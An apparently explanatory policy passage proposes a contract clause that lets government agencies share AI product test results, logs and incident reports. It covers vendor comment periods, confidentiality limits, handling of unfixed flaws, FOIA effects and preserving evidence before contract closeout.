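An agency could add a short clause on sharing when it places an order. A lawyer would need to review the wording below, but it covers the main points.

> 1. Despite any licence term to the contrary, the agency may share the results, logs and incident reports it produces, and any notice this contract requires.
> 2. It may share them with other federal agencies, with state and local governments that use or plan to buy the product, and with the foreign public bodies listed in the annex. Recipients outside the federal government must first accept these terms in writing.
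> 3. Recipients may use the evidence to choose, test, configure and monitor AI systems. They may not give logs or the vendor's documents to the vendor's competitors, or to consultants who work for those competitors.
> 4. The vendor has ten working days to comment on a result before the agency shares it, and the agency must attach the comment. The vendor may not veto sharing. The agency may send urgent warnings at once.
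> 5. For two years, the agency will keep private any documents the vendor marks as confidential. The vendor may extend this period by explaining what harm disclosure would cause. The agency will remove trade secrets from anything it shares.
> 6. Details of an unfixed flaw go only to those who need them to protect their systems. The agency may publish a general warning after 90 days, and will never publish the exact text of an attack.
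> 7. The vendor must obtain any permission it needs from the model's developer before the contract starts.

The first paragraph would have solved FEMA's problem for test evidence. An agency that also wants to share the AI's ordinary work, such as damage assessments, needs a separate right to do so.

Ten working days is enough for a vendor to check a configuration and rerun a few cases. A longer period would use up too much of a result's useful life, since results expire after six months at most and sooner if the model changes. If a vendor updated its product every two months and had 60 days to comment, other buyers would always read about the previous version.

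The two-year limit applies to documents such as test plans and evaluation summaries. It would also affect FOIA requests, because a vendor that had accepted two years of confidentiality would find it harder to claim afterwards that it supplied a document under a lasting promise. The law would still protect the vendor's trade secrets. During the two years, the written undertakings in paragraph 2 help the vendor show that it still treats the document as confidential, even though several governments have read it.

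Some vendors will ask for more money or refuse the seventh paragraph because the developer won't agree. An agency could then accept a narrower list of recipients, starting with other federal agencies, but it should not give up the right to share its own scores. It should negotiate these terms before the award. GSA lets contracting officers add its clause to existing contracts at their discretion, and an agency that reopens a contract to add it could also ask for the sharing term.

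Agencies also need to save their evidence before a contract ends. GSA's clause requires the vendor to permanently delete all government data at closeout, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency with the right to share its test logs would still lose them if they were stored only on the vendor's servers.
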